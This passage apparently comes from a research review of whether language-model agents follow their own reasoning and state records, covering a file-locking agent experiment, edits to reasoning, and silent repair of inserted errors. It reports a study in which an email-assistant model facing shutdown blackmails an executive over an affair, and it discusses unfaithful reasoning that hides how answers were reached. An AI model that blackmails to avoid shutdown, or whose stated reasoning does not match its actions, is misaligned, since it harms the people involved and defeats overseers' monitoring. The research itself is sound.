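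The agents broke the rule far less often after writing their own reasoning, and their actions followed that reasoning even when it was wrong. But changing only the facts in the reasoning almost never changed the action, probably because the plan after those facts was still there.

### Moving files while the locks change

The agent works in a small simulated file system with three log files and a report. Each file is in either a logs folder or an archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It has up to eight turns, and in each it issues one command to move a file, lock or unlock it, or check whether it is locked.

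The first message lists each file as locked or unlocked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job picks a file at random and toggles its lock. The next message names the file but doesn't give its new value. If `beta.log` starts out locked and the job toggles it once, it is now unlocked, but the only value in the text is "locked". The whole history stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out the current locks, and a simple program that replays the history gets them all right.

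Both models can reason before each command or give the command directly. Mouseli and Moayedi count an attempt whenever the agent tries to move or delete a file that is in the logs folder, and a violation whenever that file is locked. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts and 15.2% of Qwen3.5-9B's were violations. With reasoning, the rates were 1.4 to 2.3% for Qwen3-8B and 3.4 to 4.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, depending on how much of the earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt.

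Toggles did not cause most of the violations, even though they are the hard part of the task. Of the 112 log-file violations that Qwen3-8B committed without reasoning, 106 involved files that the text had last given as locked and that nothing had toggled since. To avoid those 106, the agent only had to look up the value and obey it.

### The same decisions with a correct table

To test whether knowing the state would be enough, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model and had the model choose the next command again under different conditions. In one, they prefilled an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the command. In another, the model first wrote its own reasoning. In a separate run, they asked the model whether each file was locked.

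The reporting score in the table below is the chance that the model leans more towards "locked" for a randomly chosen locked file than for a randomly chosen unlocked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reporting gives 1.

| Model | Text before the command | Reporting score | Attempts | Violations | Violations per attempt | Violations per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 0.87 | 43 | 21 | 49% | 5.25 |
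| Qwen3-8B | correct table | 1.00 | 101 | 32 | 32% | 8.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | own reasoning | 0.94 | 52 | 3 | 6% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | none | 0.76 | 52 | 21 | 40% | 5.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | correct table | 1.00 | 128 | 20 | 16% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | own reasoning | 0.79 | 46 | 2 | 4% | 0.50 |

Reporting the locks more accurately didn't lead to safer actions. Qwen3.5-9B reported the locks barely more accurately with its own reasoning than with no text, but it committed a tenth as many violations.

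The lock table lowered Qwen3-8B's violations per attempt from 49% to 32% but raised its total violations from 21 to 32 (last two columns). With the table, the model checked a lock 18 times instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79. It made more than twice as many attempts, so it committed more violations even at the lower rate.

The rate per attempt measures how well the agent picks a file once it has decided to act, while the number per 100 prompts is closer to the damage an operator should expect. Neither measures the benefit of the table, which raised Qwen3-8B's attempts on unlocked files from 22 to 69, more than the 49 it made with its own reasoning. Checking less is reasonable for an agent that already has the answer, but the agent failed when it then tried to move files that the table listed as locked.

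It also seems to have used the locations carelessly. Only 101 attempts involved files in the logs folder, so at least 47 of the 148 move commands targeted something else, presumably files already in the archive.

Extra text alone doesn't explain why reasoning helped. When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the reasoning with the same number of dots, the violation rates were 47% and 40%, about the same as with no text. Reasoning written for a different episode didn't lower the rate per attempt either. With it, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 82%.

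Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that reasoning connects the state to the commands the task allows. With only a table, the model still has to find a file that needs moving, look up its lock and apply the rule, all without writing anything down. This is plausible, but the model may also have trouble using a table whose format it didn't choose. An experimenter could add a column showing whether the agent may move each file. If violations nearly disappeared, the missing step would be applying the rule, but if they continued, the model would be making poor use of the table itself.

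### What a correct report can show

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more general version of this problem, the *knowing-doing gap*, in which a model can write out a correct solution method but fails to carry it out.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a similar mismatch in gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key and reach a goal on a grid drawn in text. They examined three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. In all three, the model correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked. Because these cases were picked for being failures, they show that the mismatch can happen, but not how often.

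The comparison also has a problem because each report comes from a separate run with a question added. Okcu and colleagues caution that the question may bring out information that the model didn't use when it acted.

Mouseli and Moayedi have evidence for this. They took prompts without a table or reasoning and ended each one with either a question about a file's lock or the cue for a command. They then used activation patching to find where the lock value had its effect. When the models answered the question, activations at the question's words accounted for up to 72% of the effect in Qwen3-8B and 75% in Qwen3.5-9B. When they wrote the command, the history after the original lock statement mattered much more, accounting for up to 57% and 39% respectively.

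The model therefore seems to retrieve the lock value partly in response to being asked. A correct report shows that the model can get the value from the prompt, but the model may not have had it in the same form when it chose the command.

Without reasoning, even the reports became unreliable once a toggle had made the written value outdated. Qwen3-8B's reporting score was 0.99 for current values but 0.28 for outdated ones. A score below 0.5 means the model tended to report the old value. Its own reasoning raised its score on outdated values to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on outdated values with or without reasoning, so it may not have been working out the new lock at all.

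### Reasoning written for the opposite lock

Mouseli and Moayedi then tested whether the agent's action follows its reasoning when the reasoning doesn't fit the history. They made two copies of a prompt that differed only in the opening lock of one log file, which nothing later in the history mentioned. The model reasoned from each copy separately. They combined each history with each piece of reasoning, as in the crossed design but with reasoning in place of the record.

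The table shows the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file.

| Lock in the history | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | locked | 0 | 0 |
| locked | unlocked | 43 | 41 |
| unlocked | locked | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| unlocked | unlocked | 45 | 41 |

The wrong reasoning was almost as effective as the right reasoning. Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs when the file was locked and the reasoning was wrong, and in 45 when the file was unlocked and the reasoning fit the history. Even in the second case it often left the file alone because it had something else to do with its turn. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history altered the decision to move the file in at most two pairs.

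Okcu and colleagues got a similar result with a model from another developer. They made 396 mismatched pairs, each combining the prompt from one grid position with part of the reasoning from another, and had the model choose a direction immediately. On average, the model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the direction that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the direction that matched the prompt.

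The two Qwen models differed on another set of pairs, in which a toggle had reversed the file's opening lock and the agent had to take that into account. The table again counts moves of the file, this time by its current lock.

| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B, locked | Qwen3-8B, unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, locked | Qwen3.5-9B, unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
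| written for the opposite lock | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

The test used 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B. Without reasoning, both models moved the file more often when it was locked than when it was unlocked, as if the toggle hadn't happened. Reasoning corrected this in Qwen3-8B, and swapping the reasoning reversed the pattern again.

Reasoning prevented most of Qwen3.5-9B's unsafe moves but did not lead to more correct ones. The model also did not check locked files more often with reasoning (111 pairs, compared with 125 without). Because it rarely moved the file at all, the swap could have little effect. The evidence that the model's action follows its reasoning therefore comes mostly from locks that never changed.

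### Changing the facts but not the plan

A swap replaces everything in the reasoning, including the facts, the inferences and the plan. To isolate the facts, Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements in the model's own reasoning about whether the file was locked, so that "beta.log is locked" became "beta.log is unlocked". They didn't change questions, conditions, goals or anything that followed from the original value. As a control, they only put the same lock words in capitals. The model then wrote its command directly after the edited reasoning.

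This is the closest the experiment comes to editing a field in a state record. It had almost no effect on whether the agent moved the file.

| Edit | Model | Pieces of reasoning edited | Moves before | Moves after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| locked → unlocked | Qwen3-8B | 107 | 0 | 0 |
| locked → unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| unlocked → locked | Qwen3-8B | 85 | 42 | 41 |
| unlocked → locked | Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 30 | 30 |

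The edits that changed a file from unlocked to locked are more worrying, because in 71 of 72 cases the agent still moved the file after its own reasoning had been changed to describe it as locked.

The edit did affect the model's report. For Qwen3-8B, the average log-odds of answering "locked" instead of "unlocked" fell from 8.3 with the capitals to 2.5 with the locked-to-unlocked edit. This is a drop in the odds from about 4,000:1 to about 12:1, which still favors the original value. The edit also made the command to move the file more likely, by about a quarter as much as a full swap did, but never enough to change the model's choice.

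In one edited example, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed `alpha.log` as unlocked but still contained the words "don't touch" beside it and the conclusion that the report was the only unlocked file. The agent locked the report and left `alpha.log` where it was, as the unedited plan required.

The plan is therefore the most likely reason that the edit failed. The edit may also have failed because the editing rule missed statements about several files at once and statements with a pronoun, such as "it's unlocked", so some of the reasoning still contained the original value. The original history is a less likely cause, since it hardly mattered in the swaps. A more direct test would change only the plan and leave every lock statement alone.

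Okcu and colleagues did something similar. They stopped the reasoning partway and added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice of direction was correct. When the model gave its likely final choice a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested direction. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred direction in only 9.6% of cases. However, the suggestion names an action, so the model may just be copying it.

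Models don't always follow a stated conclusion either. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) left the reasoning in place and added a different final answer. On difficult science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the added answer 77% of the time when it had to answer at once, but only 23% when it could write an explanation first. QwQ-32B, which was trained more directly with reinforcement learning, gave the added answer 12% of the time when it had to answer at once and 17% when it could explain first. So a model that acts on its stated plan in the file task might not do so elsewhere, especially if it can write more before it answers.

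The file experiment also doesn't show that the facts were unimportant when the model made its plan, because the edit came after the plan was complete. If the experimenters had cut the reasoning off just after the changed lock and let the model continue from there, it might have written a different plan.

The distinction matters in other kinds of reasoning too. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual sentences influenced a 14-billion-parameter model's answers to ten hard math questions. Calculations shifted the answer most when the model had to answer immediately after the sentence. When it rewrote the rest of the solution, sentences in which it made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations or recalled facts. One reason is that a model may redo a calculation that an experimenter has removed.

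Zhu and colleagues deleted everything after the number they changed, and Somov and colleagues ended the checklist before the grade, so the model had no old conclusion to repeat. People who correct a finished document often leave the old conclusion in place. If a doctor corrects one line of a checklist that already ends in a recommendation, the model may repeat that recommendation. It would be safer to delete everything that depends on the changed line and have the model write it again.

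### Notes that have gone out of date

A record can also become wrong without being edited. After reasoning, the models often wrote a short note along with the command, such as "beta.log is unlocked". The next toggle could make that note false.

For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 150 decisions where the latest such note about a log file was correct. They ran each decision with and without an announcement that the background job had just toggled that file's lock. In most cases they added the announcement themselves. Half of the toggles locked the file and half unlocked it.

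The response was measured as the change in how often the agent moved the file, counted as positive when the change fit the new lock. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no net response.

| Model | Fresh reasoning | Moves when the toggle locks the file (of 75) | Moves when the toggle unlocks the file (of 75) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 36 → 31 | 3 → 9 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 52 → 21 | 0 → 19 | 0.33 |
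| Qwen3.5-9B | no | 33 → 17 | 0 → 0 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | yes | 40 → 1 | 0 → 8 | 0.31 |

For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, the toggle prevented 31 moves and prompted 19, which gives a response of 50/150 ≈ 0.33. A response of 1 would require the agent to move the file every time it was unlocked, but the agent moved it in only 52 of 75 cases even when the note correctly gave it as unlocked, so 0.33 doesn't mean a third of perfect performance. Qwen3.5-9B often chose to check the file after a toggle that locked it, which is safe and sensible.

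The old notes didn't cause the weak response to the toggle. Without them, Qwen3-8B with reasoning off moved the file in 10 of 75 cases, whether or not a toggle had just locked it. With the notes, it moved the file in 36 cases before the toggle and 31 after. The model acted on the notes but didn't update them, so a helpful note became harmful once the toggle made it false.

Reasoning didn't always fix this. In all 21 cases where Qwen3-8B reasoned and still moved the newly locked file, it had concluded that the file was unlocked. The background job had toggled the same file earlier each time, and the model seems to have confused the two events. When Mouseli and Moayedi labeled each announcement with the command it came after, these errors fell from 26 to 13 in a new run. The labels made no clear difference without reasoning, and little difference to Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely made the error.

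Keeping earlier reasoning was a poor substitute for reasoning again, because old notes need updating. In the eight-turn episodes, reasoning at each step lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping the earlier reasoning as well lowered it by only another 0.5 points. Keeping it helped more in sixteen-turn episodes, where it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Mouseli and Moayedi point out that both models come from the same developer, that the environment is small, and that they didn't equalize computation with and without reasoning. The agent could also return to the full history at any time. They expect earlier reasoning to matter more in systems that delete or summarize old observations.

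Work on longer histories shows related failures. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants notice when a later message makes an earlier one outdated without directly contradicting it. For example, a user who has said they cycle to work later mentions a broken leg. One question is whether the old information still holds, and another is a request for help that depends on the new situation, such as a commuting plan.

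When both messages concerned the same fact, Qwen3.5-9B recognized the change in 36.0% of cases and applied it in 21.5%. When the change was indirect, as with the broken leg, the rates were 21.5% and 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better but also recognized more changes than it applied (92% versus 71% when both messages concerned the same fact, and 69% versus 55% when the change was indirect). However, the direct question mentions the old information, which makes the conflict easier to find. A few systems also did better on the practical question.

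In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), some of an agent's commands stop working partway through a task. A persistent memory usually reduced how often agents kept using the old commands, for example from 3.67 to 2.05 times per task for Qwen 3.6 27B. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number rose from 2.38 to 2.76, possibly because the agent didn't update its stored list of commands properly.

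## When the model corrects the edit instead of following it

When a model keeps its original answer after an edit, it may have ignored the changed entry, or it may have read the entry, treated it as an error and corrected it. The answer alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but the text the model writes before the answer can help, as can comparing edits of different sizes.

### Errors placed in worked solutions

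*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied such repairs in ordinary prose. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B first solved math word problems from four datasets. For each model and dataset, the researchers took 300 solutions with valid steps and a correct answer. They changed a number in each one, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They checked by hand that the wrong number would lead to a wrong answer, so a correct answer meant the model had recovered.

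Annotators then classified a recovery as faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation, or wrote the right number immediately after the wrong one, and as unfaithful if the right value simply appeared later or followed text that made no sense.

A repair counts as a *stated repair* only if the model names the error. If the model redoes a sum without saying that anything was wrong, the repair is silent, so unfaithful recoveries are only some of the silent repairs. The table shows the GSM8K results when the researchers added 1 or 101 to the correct number.

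| Model | Error | Recovered | Repair visible in the text | No visible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

Yee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of recovery have distinct mechanisms, because the same change often affected them differently. This is possible, but the two rates also constrain each other. When GPT-4 recovers from 98% of errors, one kind of recovery can hardly become more common unless the other becomes rarer.

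### What the size of an error reveals

A model that ignored the changed number would recover equally often from small and large errors. Llama 3 70B recovered from 32% of small errors and 79% of large ones inserted in the same places in the same solutions. So in nearly half of the problems, the model must have read the number in order to correct it. Most of the extra recoveries left no visible trace, so the lack of one is poor evidence that a model ignored an entry.

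The same comparison would work for a state record. An experimenter could change B from 5 to 8 in one run and from 5 to 95 in another. A model that answers 9 in the first run and 6 in the second uses the entry unless it looks implausible. If it answers 6 both times, it may be ignoring the entry or correcting even small errors.

Models also recovered more often when there were other signs that something was wrong. When Yee and colleagues garbled ten characters of the text before the error, recovery on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99% for Claude 3 Opus, with almost no visible repairs. It rose by 5 percentage points for GPT-4 and 10 for Llama 3 70B.

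Asking the models to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes" mainly made them show their repairs more often. GPT-4's recovery rate on GSM8K barely changed (79% to 80%), but the share of visible repairs rose from 52% to 65%. For Claude 3 Opus, visible repairs rose from 3% to 16%.

### Repeating the error

Recovery was much less common when the wrong number appeared twice. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95% of errors in numbers that the text had already given correctly, and from 79% of errors in newly calculated numbers. When the researchers also changed the next mention of a calculated number, GPT-4 recovered from only 26%.

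This supports changing every copy of a value in a state record, such as a program trace that lists `y` again at each step. But repeating the error doesn't reliably prevent silent repair. On the SVAMP dataset, it reduced visible repairs from 55% to 14%, but recoveries without a visible repair rose from 21% to 41%.

A model can also repair a value in one place and follow the edit in another. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's amount from $125 to $123 in both places it appeared. The model calculated Daisy's amount as 123 + 50 = 173 dollars, but then added 100 + 125 + 173 to get a total of 398. Following the edit throughout gives 396, and a full repair gives 400. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would class 398 as an error, although the steps show that the model used the edited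 value for Daisy's amount and the original value in the total.

### Unsupported answers without an edit

Researchers can also look for gaps between reasoning and answer in unedited text. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. GPT-4o-mini systematically gave the same answer to both questions, with plausible reasons each time, in 13.5% of pairs, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

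These are not silent repairs, because the model has no wrong entry to repair. The paper's experiments on hard math problems come closer. Models sometimes used a clearly invalid step to reach a correct conclusion and presented the conclusion as proved, although they called the same step illogical when asked about it in a separate run. As in a silent repair, the answer is right but the written steps don't support it.

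Yee and colleagues also looked at errors GPT-4 made on its own. Among 74 flawed solutions, seven contained a calculation error that carried through to later steps, and six more skipped steps in a way that resembled an unfaithful recovery. So errors like the inserted ones do occur naturally, but they are a small part of what goes wrong in practice.

### How reasoning models respond to altered traces

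More recent models write a long draft before they answer, which gives them more room to object to an edit. Xiong and colleagues inserted misleading steps, as well as the conclusions described earlier, into the drafts of six open reasoning models. One kind of step restated a multiple-choice question with the labels shifted by one, so that the old option A became B. A model that accepts the new labels should change its final letter to match, while one that rejects them should say so and keep its letter. Either response counts as faithful, but keeping the old letter without comment does not.

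Averaged over all inserted steps, the models were faithful in 46 to 58% of cases on hard science questions. Models that explicitly corrected a step usually reached the matching conclusion more reliably than those that seemed to accept it.

QwQ-32B handled the new labels faithfully in 40% of cases when the step was phrased like ordinary forward reasoning, but in 69% when it was phrased like a decision to go back and check. Relabeling is similar to editing a record in that both imply an exact answer. The effect of phrasing shouldn't carry over to editing a field, though, because the number changes while the wording around it stays the same.

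Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted longer passages of flawed reasoning at the start of the drafts of 12 open models. Their definition of faithfulness has two main parts:

- **Consistency:** each part of the response has to support the same answer as the part before it, unless the model points out the flaw that made it change course.
- **Influence:** the model's new reasoning or its answer has to differ from what it gave without the insertion.

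By this definition, 50.3% of responses were faithful. The rate was 24% for code, 28% for math and 70% for legal questions.

A silent repair fails the consistency test, as Han and colleagues intend, but an immediate stated repair fails the influence test. Suppose the model originally argued for option A and the inserted passage supports B. The model writes that the passage contains a mistake, explains the mistake, and then argues for A. Although the model disclosed the correction, the response counts as unfaithful because its reasoning and answer support the same option as before.

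Han and colleagues attribute 54% of the failures in math to a lack of influence. A response that fails only the influence test must have pointed out the flaw, because otherwise switching from B back to A would have made it inconsistent. So if the paper's categories of failure don't overlap, the model openly corrected the edit in more than half of the math failures.

The same problem affects the comparison of training methods. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers make reasoning less faithful. But such training can also teach models to recover from bad starts, and this definition penalizes some of those recoveries even when the model explains them.

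One of the seven tasks uses tables, and Qwen3-32B scored 90% on it while gpt-oss-20b scored 23%. These rates don't measure how a model treats a changed cell in its own record, because the table was part of the input and the inserted passage argued for a wrong verdict about it.

### Do models notice the change?

A model can correct an edited entry without detecting the edit, since it might treat the wrong number as its own mistake. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a model detected inserted text and whether it returned to its original choice. They used harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option across seven rewordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option, let the model continue, and afterwards asked it whether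 any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

When the inserted text was reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference in 49% of cases and identified the text as foreign in 35%. It never identified unaltered text as foreign. In 25% of all cases, it moved away from the inserted preference but then said the text was its own. In another 11%, it followed the preference but then identified the text as foreign.

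A model that moves away from a preference while still claiming the text as its own is doing something different from a silent repair. In one example, the model argues for blockbuster games and then writes that, if it is being honest, it leans towards indie games. It changes course openly and doesn't attribute the earlier text to anyone else. The later question required an immediate answer without reasoning. With the strongest prompting Wang and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 95% of the inserted reasoning.

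Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to say it wasn't theirs, but had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their own preference. Returning depended most on whether the inserted text argued against that preference.

A changed digit offers almost no stylistic cues that it was edited. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with a prompt that told it to look for unnatural phrasing, abrupt changes of style and an opening in someone else's voice. None of these would help it detect a 9 edited into a JSON field. The model would have to notice that the value is wrong, and even then it couldn't tell an edit from its own mistake.

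If an experimenter asks the model about tampering, it is important to ask the same question after unedited records. In tests on software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the earlier messages it saw, including most of those from its own successful attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had added to another model's messages. A model that says someone changed its record may therefore be responding to a detail of the test software.

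The position of the text also affects whether the model treats it as its own. GPT-5.1 doesn't let users prefill its reasoning, so Han and colleagues put the flawed passage in an earlier assistant message and asked the model to continue. GPT-5.1 often called the passage the user's reasoning and criticized it. That response is reasonable, but it shows how the model treats someone else's work rather than its own.

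### Text the model would not have written

A more general objection to inserted text is that, if the model would never have written the new entry, its response may show how it handles something strange instead of how it uses its own records. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection about written reasoning and proposes *resampling* as an alternative. The model writes many continuations from the same point, and the experimenter selects those that happen to contain the desired content.

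The researchers compared the two methods in a fictional scenario where a model, working as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose the affair. They tried to prevent this by adding sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns, or that suggested another approach. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely.

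One reason is that handwritten text more often had no effect on what the models wrote next (24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled text). In math, however, 9.2% of handwritten sentences had no effect, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in math depend less on context. The objection may be weaker for state records, which are more like math problems than decisions about blackmail.

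Whether a model wrote the draft itself seems to matter in some tests but not others. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, inserting steps into a draft gave similar average results whether the draft came from the same model or another one. When the researchers changed the draft's conclusion instead, the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed the changed conclusion more often in their own drafts than in another model's on the difficult science questions. The 14-billion-parameter model followed it 59% of the time in its own drafts and 46% of the time in another model's.

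Resampling takes a lot of compute, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge. They generated 100 continuations for each sentence, so a draft of 50 sentences would take 5,000 continuations, and 20 such drafts would take 100,000. Rare values require even more sampling. If a model writes 9 for B once in a thousand attempts, an experimenter needs about a thousand samples on average to get one example.

### Natural values for a field

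For a single field, inserting and resampling differ less than they seem to. A standard language model keeps no separate record of who chose a token, so if two texts are identical up to and including the 9, the model computes the same activations whether it generated the 9 or an experimenter typed it. The edit can still be unnatural if the 9 was very unlikely after the preceding text.

An experimenter with an open model can check how probable each value is before making the edit, and choose a wrong one that the model could plausibly have written, unlike the impossible carries in some multiplication edits. Yee and colleagues' results for small and large errors suggest that the choice of wrong value matters.

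Choosing a probable edit may not be enough to make the model follow it. Macar and colleagues also had an agent choose sentences with the help of the model's probabilities, and these still had less effect than resampled ones. A sentence can be likely word by word and still not fit the argument around it. A number in a field is less prone to this problem, but it can still contradict other entries. Deleting everything after the edited field removes the later contradictions, but any earlier working that leads to the old value remains.

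Comparing the model's own mistakes with inserted ones would show how much the remaining clashes matter. An experimenter could have the model write the record many times for the same problem, find runs where it wrote 4 for B by mistake, and insert a 4 into runs where it had correctly written 5. If the model continues from its own 4 in 90% of runs but from the inserted 4 in only 50%, edits understate how much it relies on its record when the mistake is its own. If the rates are similar, the objection matters little for this kind of edit.

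Using the same problem matters because natural mistakes are more common on hard problems. Even then, whatever led the model to write 4 may also lead it to the matching answer, so continuing from a natural mistake is weaker evidence of dependence than following an inserted one. Easy records may also contain few natural mistakes, as Qwen3-8B's 8,000 correct counts in the ledger task show.

### Is silent repair a fault?

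Xiong et al. and Han et al. both treat silent repair as a fault, mainly because it prevents people from using the written reasoning to check how the model reached its answer. Yee et al. also argue that a correct answer with no visible basis is hard to audit. Xiong et al. accept that departing from a faulty draft can improve accuracy, but they consider consistency more important for monitoring.

Most users, however, would rather get the right answer than have the model faithfully continue from a mistake. As with the edited program traces, a model that rejects a wrong entry may still rely on correct ones in ordinary use.

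The test itself can prevent the model from reporting an error it has found. When Somov and colleagues prefilled a checklist up to the words "Final grade", the model could write only a number. It seems unfair to treat this the same as a model failing to mention the error when it had a whole page to explain.

Silent repair is a fault for auditing purposes if the model had room to mention the error and didn't. A stated repair gives the user the right answer and warns them that the record is wrong. Developers could make repairs easier to state by adding a corrections field to the record and telling the model to use it. Yee and colleagues' results with their prompt suggest this could make more repairs visible, though the prompt left most of Claude 3 Opus's repairs unexplained.

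Steering is harder because the model may not be able to distinguish a deliberate change from a mistake. If a doctor changes a finding on a checklist and the model changes it back, the doctor's instruction has failed, even if the model explains why. But the explanation at least lets the doctor see that the recommendation doesn't reflect the new finding and tell the model that the change was intentional.
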